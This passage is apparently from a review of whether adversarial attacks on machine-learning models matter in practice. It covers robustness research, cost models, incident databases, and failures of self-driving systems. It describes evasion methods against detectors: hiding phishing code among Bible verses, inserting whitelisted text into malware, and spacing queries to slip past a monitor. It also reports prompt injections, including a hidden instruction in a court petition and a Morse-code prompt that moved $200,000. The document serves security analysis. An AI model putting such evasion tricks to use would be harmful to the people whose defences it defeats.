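An attacker can also submit an unmodified picture and hope that the model gets it wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test-set attack. A model with 95% accuracy errs on one picture in 20, so someone who can submit random pictures needs about 20 tries on average to find an error, and can then submit the same picture repeatedly. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures people had posted that fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog, including pictures of a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

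Many defences against small perturbations make it easier to fool a classifier by submitting unaltered pictures until it gets one wrong. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, measured a classifier of small pictures before and after training it to resist changes of 8/255. Its accuracy on pictures altered by a white-box attack rose from 2% to 52%, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 93% to 83%. A person submitting random unaltered pictures would need about 6 tries to find an error instead of 14.

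Gilmer and colleagues inferred that researchers should treat any loss of ordinary accuracy as a loss of security. Goodfellow disagreed in a subsection of the same paper. He argued that the number of errors matters in ordinary use, but that security depends more on whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them and use them against other models. The fast gradient sign method produces one altered picture from each original. That is a tiny fraction of all possible pictures, but most undefended models are very likely to misclassify it, and an attacker who has the gradient can compute it directly. He thought that developers should weigh ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack according to how often they expect attacks.

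Goodfellow is right that counting errors is not enough. A man who wants a camera to misidentify his face needs an error close to his own picture, and the test-set attack may only offer him somebody else's face. But Goodfellow's criteria don't favour limiting perturbations to ε. Drawing a line across the digit was also an attack that was easy to find and repeat, and it did not require the gradient. By his reasoning, developers should test whichever attack is easiest to carry out, which may well be a visible one.

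### A toy game for basic research

In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a lecture from summer 2018, Goodfellow called norm-bounded perturbations a toy game and compared them to fruit flies, which biologists study because they are convenient. He said that real attacks would not stay within the norm bound ε.

He wanted a limit mainly so that a computer could check a classifier's answers; what people can see had little to do with it. To test a classifier on an arbitrary picture, a researcher needs the right answer, which a person normally has to supply. If no change within ε alters what a picture shows, the original label is right for every picture within that distance, so a computer can check the answers using that label. On this view, ε should be as large as possible while the label stays correct.

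This reply gives up the security claim and relies instead on the hope that whatever solved the toy game would also help with harder problems. By Goodfellow's own account, this was not happening in 2018, because the best defences were trained directly on the measure and failed outside the limit. Researchers have not made much more progress on the toy game since. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critique of research on attacking language models, describe even robustness to norm-bounded changes as largely unsolved.

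Research on norm-bounded perturbations can still be worthwhile, even if nobody ever attacks a product, provided it explains what networks learn and why such small changes mislead them. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, defend the research for this explanatory value, although they advise most companies against using robust machine learning.

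### Small changes as a minimum requirement

Another defence of the standard rules, from Rando and colleagues, keeps a link to security. An attacker who may change a picture in any way may also change it slightly, so a model that fails on slight changes will fail against him too. Resisting slight changes is therefore necessary for security, even if it is not sufficient.

Random testing can hardly distinguish a system that never fails from one that fails once in a billion times, because a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore recommends using attacks to search deliberately for the worst case, whether or not a real attacker exists. This is a good reason to search for errors, but a search within ε covers only images nearly identical to the test photographs. Snow on a sign, glare, or a branch hiding half the sign will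 change the image by far more than ε.

The claim that robustness to small changes is a minimum requirement also assumes that no change within ε alters the right answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this can be false. They turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and overly robust models still labelled it a 3. They then examined a classifier mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct label on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. They altered digits within that limit to look like other digits. The guaranteed robustness caused the classifier to mislabel many of them. It agreed with people on 60% of the digits altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand.

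A limit of 0.4 allows changes of about 102 of the 255 brightness levels, and handwritten digits are unusually easy to turn into one another. Changes of 4/255 cannot turn a photograph of a cat into one of a dog, so it is safe to assume that an image keeps its true label at the limits usual for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues expect the problem to reach photographs once models can resist much larger changes. They also proved that constructing a distance measure that always agrees with human labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier, so a better measure would be hard to find.

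The requirement is also necessary only where an attacker can deliver a small change to the model's input. Someone who uploads a file can do this, but someone who alters a road sign often can't. Robustness to changes of 4/255 might therefore add little protection for a car's sign reader, even against a skilled attacker.

Some recent work offers guarantees against small perturbations. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) is a tutorial on networks that limit how fast their output can change as the input changes. Suppose the gap between the two highest scores is 3, and the design ensures that the gap changes by at most 10 for each unit of L2 distance, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Then no change smaller than 0.3 can alter the label. The user can compute this limit from a single pass through the network. This is an advance on earlier defences, 18 of which had turned out by 2018 to be weaker than first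 reported, because no cleverer attack can overturn the guarantee. But turning one black pixel white is a change of about 1.73, so the guarantee in this example would not cover that change or a larger one, such as a sticker.

The other recent arguments for the norm-bounded model mostly concern measurement. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) argues that an attacker with no limits can get past almost any defence, so researchers need some limit to compare defences at all. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also calls the norm-bounded model a natural starting point, but criticises it for treating all directions of change alike and applying one limit to every picture.

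Clear rules made results easier to compare, but did not make them reliable. Schwinn and colleagues themselves report that later tests broke most of the defences proposed under those rules, often with existing methods. Finding the worst change within ε is computationally intractable in general, so a failed attack may only mean that the attacker searched badly. Schwinn and colleagues also acknowledge the objection that simplified problems widen the gap between research and real threats, since models that resist norm-bounded attacks may still fail on colour changes, bad weather or patches. Rando and colleagues ask authors to state whether they are studying a real vulnerability or trying to understand the science, a request close to one Gilmer and colleagues made seven years earlier.

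### What robustness is worth

Even a robust model that works may cost its owner more than it saves, because it is less accurate on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues compared the costs. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Let k be the cost of an error caused by an attack, relative to that of an ordinary error.

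They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. Its expected cost per input is then

(1 − p)(1 − A) + kp

They also assume that the robust model stops every attack, so it misjudges attacked inputs only as often as any others. Its expected cost is

(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + kp(1 − A + z)

Setting the two equal and solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

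The paper's simplified equation omits a factor of z, but this result follows from the two costs as Raff and colleagues state them.

Suppose A is 95%, and 100 of 10,000 inputs are attacks. If all errors cost the same, the ordinary model makes 495 ordinary errors and 100 attack errors, or 595 in total. A robust model with an accuracy of 94.05% also makes 595, so the break-even loss is 0.95 percentage points. The result changes greatly when attack errors are more expensive:

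| Share of inputs that are attacks | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 points | 0.9 points | 8.6 points |
| 1% | 0.95 points | 8.7 points | 48 points |
| 10% | 9.5 points | 50 points | 87 points |

The formula therefore does not establish that most companies can do without robust models, because that conclusion depends on p and k. Raff and colleagues estimated these from their own judgement and experience, though their review of recorded cases also suggests that such attacks are rare. They accept that k can be very large. For example, a bank may recover a loan approved by mistake, but not money that a fraudster has already moved abroad. Raff and colleagues recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. For most other companies they prefer cheaper measures, such as checking a random sample of predictions, retraining the model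 often, or requiring users to provide a credit card before they get access.

Both of their assumptions about attacks favour the robust model, and measured figures are less favourable. The small-image classifier tested in 2024 lost 10.5 points of accuracy on ordinary images and still misclassified 48% of the images altered by the white-box attack. If 1% of inputs were attacks of that kind, an attack error would have to do about 21 times as much harm as an ordinary one to justify using the robust model. If the robust model had stopped every attack, 13 times as much harm would have been enough.

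Goodfellow had made a similar comparison in 2018. If all errors counted equally, one ImageNet defence was worth using only when at least about 7.1% of inputs were attacks, and that threshold would rise if someone found a stronger attack. Both calculations treat p, the share of inputs that are attacks, as fixed, but Goodfellow pointed out that attackers may target the weaker model more often. A robust model might then save money by deterring attacks that neither calculation includes.

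### The model as part of a system

Raff and colleagues' cheaper measures protect the system without making the model robust. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had recommended this approach in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), after examining machine-learning systems that had millions of users and to which they had full access. Their experience supported the 2018 argument that most of the relevant attackers could not make tiny changes to a model's input and did not have to keep their changes small. Simpler attacks were more likely and just as hard to prevent. Many weaknesses came from the code that combined the outputs of several models, and a more accurate model would not have removed them.

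Evtimov and colleagues also reported that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew everything about the system. They suggested that a system should stop answering after several suspicious inputs, much as a website locks an account after several wrong passwords. They did not name the products or give any counts, so the claim about first attempts is informed testimony rather than a measurement.

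Gilmer and colleagues thought the standard attacker had too little freedom to change the input. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* took the argument further, objecting that he also has too much access, because he may know the whole model and query it as often as he likes. Reviewers then expect a defence to withstand him without help from the rest of the system. The paper's lead author, Kevin Eykholt, had also led the experiments with stickers on stop signs, which the paper lists among attacks that assume privileged access to the model. The team counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and 4 on defences at two leading security conferences in 2023.

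One of those attacks, for example, would let a hospital employee hide improper access to patient records from a model that detects unusual requests. Even in the more realistic version, the employee has to know roughly 30% of a week's requests, or nearly 25,000. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 a week. Somebody in the IT department might know more, but could probably bypass the model altogether.

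The team then tested how detectable an attack is while the attacker is still preparing it. They attacked their two classifiers of small pictures 100 times each with a white-box method and with Square, a black-box method. Without monitoring, every attack eventually succeeded. They added Blacklight, an existing detector that compares each query with the last 50 and raises an alarm if it nearly matches one of them. The attacker now had to cause an error before the alarm went off.

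| Attack | Classifier | Successes in 100 without monitoring | Successes in 100 with Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Ordinary | 100 | 41 |
| White-box | Trained to resist | 100 | 7 |
| Square | Ordinary | 100 | 24 |
| Square | Trained to resist | 100 | 13 |

The white-box rows are hard to interpret, because an attacker who has the model could prepare the picture on his own computer and send only the finished version. The Square rows are more relevant to an online service. They suggest that combining robust training with monitoring works better than monitoring alone, though the gap between 24 and 13 is modest for 100 trials.

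An attacker who suspects monitoring can hide his queries among ordinary pictures. With 35 rounds of these between rounds of the attack, Square succeeded 23 times against the robust classifier instead of 13, and with longer gaps an attack almost always succeeded. Eykholt and colleagues claim only that monitoring makes attacks slower and more expensive, which it still does when the attacker hides his queries this way. They found no false alarms in three standard collections, including one of 117,577 photographs of landmarks. Real users may cause some, since people often upload several nearly identical shots of the same thing.

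Monitoring also depends on whether the attacker must use the company's service while preparing the attack. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that he could send ordinary-looking queries, train a copy of the model on the answers and attack the copy in private. Morgulis's team did not need the answers, because they designed their speed-limit signs using their own classifiers.

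## Records of attacks on deployed systems

Only records of real attacks can show whether people use adversarial examples to profit or cause harm. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or in which an attacker had computed a gradient.

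### The database since that search

The database has grown a great deal since 2022, and its editors regularly summarize new incidents. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 109 incidents added from February to April 2026 into eleven groups, and Atherton later sorted the 148 added from May to July into ten. Neither list has a group for adversarial examples. The largest group in each is scams, many of which use deepfakes (synthetic pictures, video or voices that imitate real people). Deepfakes also dominated the 346 incidents logged for 2025, according to an analysis reported by TechRound (2026).

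The closest group in the spring list covers cybersecurity and "adversarial AI operations", and none of its five incidents involved an altered image. They were an AI-assisted spam campaign, malicious add-ons for an AI agent, the alleged copying of a model's abilities through fraudulent accounts, a break-in by an autonomous hacking agent, and the misuse of a chatbot to steal government data.

Three incidents in the summer list come closer, because someone reportedly designed an input to mislead an automated system:

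- Fraudsters in Ahmedabad used deepfakes to change the mobile number linked to a businessman's record in Aadhaar, India's national identity system.
- A petition to a Brazilian labour court contained a hidden instruction meant to manipulate an AI system called Galileu.
- A user of X wrote a prompt in Morse code that induced a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens.

Like an imperceptible perturbation, the hidden instruction was meant to go unnoticed by a person reading the petition. But it was written in ordinary language, and its author did not need to know anything about the model's gradient. Incidents 1471 to 1592 make up most of the summer list, and none of their titles mentions a perturbed image, a patch or a sticker.

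### Phishing pages that confused a detector

Public reports cover only what somebody chose to report, so Apruzzese's team also looked at data from a security company. The company ran a deep-learning detector for phishing websites, which imitate a real company's site to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave about 9,000 phishing pages uncertain scores, close to the boundary between phishing and legitimate, so human experts had to check them.

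If attackers were making the smallest change that fooled the detector, their pages should fall near its decision boundary. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority of the pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. They then examined a small number of the others. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* includes screenshots of 100 "evasive" pages, which use tricks that had been known for decades.

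MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, runs a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS, which includes what appears to be the same case. APromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, a copy of that record, counts the tricks:

| Trick | Count |
|---|---|
| Company name written in another style | 25 |
| Logo blurred | 23 |
| Logo cropped | 20 |
| Company name left out | 16 |
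| Logo left out | 13 |
| Another logo used instead | 12 |
| Logo stretched | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Login obscured | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so if they describe the 100 pages, some pages used more than one trick. The tricks worked against a model that looks for pages resembling those of well-known brands. If the logo is blurred or stretched, the model may fail to match it to the brand, though a visitor still recognises it. Other parts of the detection system caught the pages anyway.

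The counts don't show whether attackers meant to evade the detector. A criminal may have blurred a logo for that purpose, or may just have copied a poor image. The sample also contains only pages that the detector couldn't classify confidently. An attacker with a good copy of the model could have altered a page so that the detector confidently classified it as legitimate, and no expert would have reviewed it. The data are therefore good evidence that crude tricks are common, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones.

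### What experts do when they have to evade a model

A 2021 contest showed attackers at work, although they had permission. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) describes the rules. Nine participants received ten artificial phishing pages and had to get each one past seven detection models, for a maximum of 70 points. They could submit pages and see the resulting scores, but had no access to the models. Ties went to the participant who had made fewer queries.

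Four participants scored 70 points, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The organisers had needed about 5,000 in their own trials, even though their testers knew something about the system. The participant who made the most queries, 110,222, scored only 3 points.

The winning team came from the security company Kaspersky. It first considered training copies of the models and attacking those, but another participant already had full marks with 343 queries, and copying would have taken far more, so the team drew on its knowledge of phishing instead. Adding a large block of hidden Wikipedia text evaded three of the seven models. After several failures, the team converted the whole phishing page into a string of letters and digits and scattered pieces of it among Bible verses. The models' input was then mostly ordinary prose, and a short program in the page reassembled the original when a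 visitor opened it.

Ryan Reeves, who came third, tried the home pages of popular websites until he found one, Adobe's, that all seven models accepted. He then used it to disguise the phishing page.

In one sense these changes were less perceptible than any in the image experiments, because the rules required a screenshot of the altered page to match the original exactly. But an attacker has no need to keep the changes small, since a web page contains code that visitors never see and he can alter as much of it as he likes. Kaspersky pointed out that, because of this, real products do not rely on a page's code alone.

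The best teams worked by hand partly because the scoring rule penalised methods that need many queries. The rule did not penalise time, and according to Apruzzese and colleagues, the team with 320 queries was the last to submit, while the team with 608 was the first. Researchers usually measure the effort behind an attack in queries, which leaves out the hours a person spends thinking.

A parallel contest on malicious software provides more direct evidence about gradients, because Kaspersky's team computed them there. The team trained a neural network on a public collection of files, used gradient steps to find changes that made a malicious file look harmless, and built files with those changes. These files also fooled other models that the team had trained on the same collection, but five of the six models in the contest detected them.

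The team had more success after training another model to find which features of a file mattered most and copying those features from a harmless Windows program. The new files earned enough points for second place, but the organisers then found that some no longer worked, and the team finished sixth. As with the stickers on cars, an attack that transferred well among the attacker's own models did much worse against somebody else's. However, this was a single attempt by one team, and a better attack might have transferred.

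### Asking the people who run the systems

Companies may know of attacks that never reach a public database. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations, 22 of them in fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity. They asked each to choose the one kind of attack that would harm it most. Ten chose poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the data used to train a model. Two chose adversarial examples, and none chose adversarial examples in the physical world. (The published answers add up to 29, so one organisation may have been counted twice.)

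These answers show what the organisations worried about, not whether they had been attacked. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that physical attacks ranked low because the organisations did not make products such as cars or drones. One security analyst said that their company's main problems were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked about experience. Of 139 people who worked with machine learning, 24 (17.3%) said that someone or something had circumvented one of their AI systems. Their descriptions reduce that number considerably:

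| What the respondent described | People |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another security problem, such as the theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

One of the three reports of evasion concerned people who sent spam to improve their chances in a job search. The other two concerned self-driving vehicles whose image recognition errors led to dangerous route planning. The vehicle cases would be the most relevant in the survey if the errors were deliberate, but the respondents doubted that they were, and vehicles also misread scenes without any attacker. The survey therefore contains no clear case of a deliberate attack on an image model.

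Another respondent had watched users evade a spam and abuse filter by trial and error, as the phishers did. The users tried different comments to find out what triggered the filter, then shared the results with others.

The 139 people were not a random sample, because Grosse and colleagues recruited them through personal contacts and online communities. In a random sample of that size, the absence of any clear case would suggest that at most about 2% of such people had seen one. Few of the 139 worked in computer vision, and they could not report attacks they had never noticed.

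A newer survey by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, helps explain the low numbers. It asked 271 practitioners what an outsider could do with their systems. Only 4.1% gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, which a white-box attack requires. A black-box attack was possible in 34.6% of cases. Systems usually allowed either very few queries or an unlimited number. Only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit between 100 and 1,000, the range that most of the published black-box attacks in the paper's comparison needed.

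Models that watch network traffic for intruders are even less exposed, because outsiders can neither inspect nor query them. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) therefore call an attacker with access to the gradient highly unrealistic. But lack of access can't fully explain the missing attacks. If about a third of systems are open to a black-box attack, many people could have attacked them, and apparently either didn't or weren't noticed.

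### Eight cases under examination

Raff and colleagues, whose cost comparison depends on how often attacks happen, reviewed eight supposedly real or practical attacks. They took most of them from MITRE ATLAS and added some well-known research papers. They left out ATLAS cases that had no other detailed source, and cases in which people had fooled a system without using machine learning themselves. The second exclusion should have tilted the sample towards sophisticated attacks.

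| Case | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Researchers added harmless-looking text to malicious files | Disclosed to the company |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Researchers trained a copy of the filter and attacked the copy | Disclosed to the company |
| Translation service | Researchers copied a model by querying it | Academic demonstration |
| Face recognition on a hat | Researchers printed a patch and wore it | Academic demonstration |
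| Speaker verification | Researchers played a computed sound while speaking | Academic demonstration |
| Face recognition company | A badly configured server exposed code and training data | Possible help to a later attacker |
| Search results | Google presented evidence that Microsoft's Bing had copied its results | Microsoft denied it, and Google lost little or no market share |
| Chinese tax office | Criminals passed face checks with stolen photographs and deepfakes | $77 million stolen |

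Only the tax fraud clearly combined a malicious attacker, a deceived model and serious harm, and it did not involve a perturbation.

The Cylance case shows how an attacker can evade a product without computing a gradient. Cylance's antivirus program used machine learning to recognise malicious files and a whitelist to prevent false alarms. Two security researchers reverse-engineered the program and learned which pieces of text the whitelist relied on. They inserted that text into malicious files, which the program then classified as harmless.

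Raff and colleagues describe the Cylance attack as a rediscovery of the "good word" attack, in which a spammer adds innocent words to a message. Researchers had published on that attack in 2005, eight years before the first imperceptible-perturbation attacks on photographs. The Cylance attack had a plausible criminal use, and the product was on sale to home users, so anyone could have reverse-engineered it in the same way. Raff and colleagues therefore thought a more robust model was one of the few workable remedies. But they classify the case as a vulnerability that outsiders disclosed and the company acted on, and they report no harm to customers.

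The attack on Proofpoint's spam filter was closer to the laboratory method. The filter left metadata that readers do not normally see in the emails it processed, and the researchers used it to train their own copy of the filter. They then found messages that fooled the copy and used them against the real filter, a transfer attack like the one on speed-limit signs. The attack got past the machine-learning model, but Raff and colleagues note that the researchers had not attacked the other parts of Proofpoint's detection system, which kept working. This case also ended with a disclosure and no reported harm.

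Computed attacks can succeed against a live service when the attacker has the model. APromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, a copy of another ATLAS record, describes an attack by a red team, a group authorized to attack systems to find weaknesses. The team used the target model and its data to compute adversarial examples offline, tested them through the service's public interface, and achieved its goals on the production system. Unauthorized attackers would first have had to steal the model.

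The "realized" label in ATLAS does not establish that criminals have used imperceptible perturbations. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels of evidence: "feasible" if a technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. insidejob's *Craft Adversarial Data*, a copy of one ATLAS entry, lists the making of adversarial data as realized. The definition in MITRE's *Craft Adversarial Data* allows for changes that people can see, so a phishing page with a stretched logo could justify the label. The related entry, MITRE's *Evade AI Model*, also includes deepfakes that fool a biometric check.

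### Deepfakes against face checks

The criminals who defrauded the Chinese tax office exploited the face check it used to validate invoices. They obtained photographs of other people, turned them into deepfakes that moved as the system expected a live person to move, and issued invoices in those people's names. Raff and colleagues suggest that fingerprints, in-person registration or a cryptographic key would have made the fraud much harder.

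A perturbation is meant to change a model's output without changing what a person sees, whereas a deepfake is meant to look like the victim to everyone, including a clerk who checks it. A model that resisted every change up to 8/255 would still accept the deepfake, because the face in it resembles the victim's. The defender has to establish that a live person is in front of the camera, which is a different problem from labelling the picture correctly. The Aadhaar fraud of 2026 suggests that criminals still find deepfakes useful.

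### How much the silence is worth

A successful imperceptible attack would be hard to notice. The victim might attribute the error to an ordinary fault, as the two respondents with self-driving vehicles did. A company that recognised an attack might not disclose it. Most of the organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed said they lacked the tools to secure their machine-learning systems, and security engineers mostly could not detect or respond to attacks on them. Atherton says the database covers a fraction of what happens, and warns that clusters of incidents partly reflect what the editors chose to research. Apruzzese and colleagues ended their presentation by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

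A simple calculation shows how much this objection matters. Let d be the chance that a successful attack ends up in the public record. If there have been N such attacks, and each has the same independent chance of being recorded, the probability that none appears is

(1 − d)ᴺ

Suppose, using invented figures, that victims notice half of all attacks, correctly identify a tenth of those, and make a fifth of the identified ones public. The probability d that an attack enters the record is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1%. With 300 attacks, the probability of an empty record would be about 5%. An empty record would be surprising if there had been many more than 300 attacks, but quite compatible with 50. It would make more than about 30 attacks unlikely if d were 10%, and more than about 3,000 unlikely if d were 0.1%.

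The strength of the empty record as evidence depends on d, which varies with the kind of attack. If a patch on a sign caused a serious crash, investigators would examine the scene, and the patch might still be there. If a perturbed image helped someone steal millions, the victim would eventually notice the loss, as the Chinese tax office presumably did. Journalists and security companies would also be interested in a first confirmed case, which makes it more likely to become public. For attacks that cause a crash or a large theft, d is probably high enough for the empty record to be real evidence that they are rare or have not happened.

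The records also contain attacks on models, including the instruction hidden in the Brazilian petition, the deepfakes used in the Aadhaar fraud and the blurred logos on the phishing pages. People therefore notice and report some attempts to deceive models, and the reported attempts are consistently simple. This may be partly because simple attacks are easier to recognize. A hidden sentence is easy to understand once someone finds it, while a faint pattern of noise looks like a poor-quality image.

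The lack of records is weakest as evidence against attacks where a single success does little visible damage. If someone perturbs a forbidden picture and a moderation filter lets it through, the platform sees one more missed picture among many. Nobody loses money or investigates, and the company has no particular reason to compare the file with an original. Thousands of such attacks could take place without being recorded in any database.

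## Ordinary failures of deployed vision systems

Systems that recognise road scenes and faces also fail when nobody is trying to fool them, and American regulators and crash investigators have documented some of these failures in detail. Some were recognition errors. In others, the software perceived the scene correctly but planned the wrong action, or a person misused or neglected the system.

### The crash in Tempe

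On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline of how the software classified the woman, from the first detection by radar to the last ones by lidar:

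| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
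| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

The software never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. Changing her label did more damage than any single wrong label, because the software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions and discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It assumed that unknown objects were stationary and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. As a result, it never recognized that she was crossing, although she had been doing so for several seconds.

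The car had enough room to stop for much of that time. By a rough calculation, it needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph within the limits Uber had set on automatic braking. It was about 110 metres from the woman when radar first detected her, and still just under 50 metres away when the software first labelled her a bicycle.

The software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then suppressed braking for a full second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. By then the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, so the software began only a gradual slowdown, as Uber had designed it to. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking. The operator was looking down towards her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate safety culture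 contributing.

The crash involved a perception error that other parts of Uber's system made much worse. Each time the software changed an object's label, it erased useful information. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, the tracker kept track of a stop sign through several missed frames, which made a hiding attack harmless. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history after a change of label, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could not prevent a collision.

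IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that before the fatal crash, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. Most were minor rear-end collisions, and some may not have been the software's fault.

### Glare, fog and dust

Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision. It relies only on cameras; Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021. In October 2024, after four reported crashes, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car-safety regulator, began investigating how FSD performs in poor visibility.

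NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. Tesla's FSD includes software meant to detect when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. NHTSA learned of more crashes in similar conditions from Tesla's answers. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

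These are the closest cases in the official records to the laboratory errors, since a camera image changed and the model missed an object that was there. But the change was usually easy to see. A driver may see glare or dust without realising that the software can't cope with it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) raises the possibility that the drivers in the nine crashes didn't know they needed to intervene. NHTSA also asks Tesla for everything related to an internal document, "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of using cameras alone.

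Tesla began work on an update to its detection software in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash. By the company's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can seek a recall, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. The upgraded investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). The agency was also checking whether six more crashes were related. It gave Tesla until 23 September to answer some of its questions (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

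Nine crashes among more than three million vehicles can't be converted into a failure rate, because nobody has published how far these cars drove on FSD in glare or fog. Many failures presumably didn't lead to a crash because the driver braked in time. NHTSA also thinks that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

### Robotaxis and school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, driverless taxis operated by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, repeatedly failed to stay stopped for such buses. These failures alone do not establish that the taxis' cameras missed the lights or the sign.

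Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives another explanation. The cars slowed or stopped for school buses, then moved off too early. Waymo had designed them not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles, and an August 2025 software release changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and move it out of the way. This was an error of prediction and planning, which perfect recognition of school buses would not have prevented.

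The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and of no collisions. When NHTSA (2025) opened its investigation, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so there was roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. The true rate of violations could be higher, because police or a camera on the bus had to record each one. A rate per mile is also a poor measure of an error that can happen only near a stopped school bus.

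Waymo finished installing a correction in November 2025, but its cars continued to pass school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one case, from Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote assistant about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus during that stop. The query suggests the car's software was uncertain, but the wrong answer came from a person. These findings are preliminary.

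Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 vehicles on 9 November 2026 to assess whether the correction was adequate. Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, and NHTSA said that most of the incidents it knew of happened after the correction. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). The cause of most of the later incidents is still unknown, so some may have been perception errors.

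Other Waymo recalls are harder to classify. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) followed an incident in April 2026, when an empty car came to an impassable flooded section of a 40 mph road. NHTSA described another recall in which cars could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix to detect and avoid such zones, so the fault may have involved perception as well as planning.

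### Cones on the bonnet

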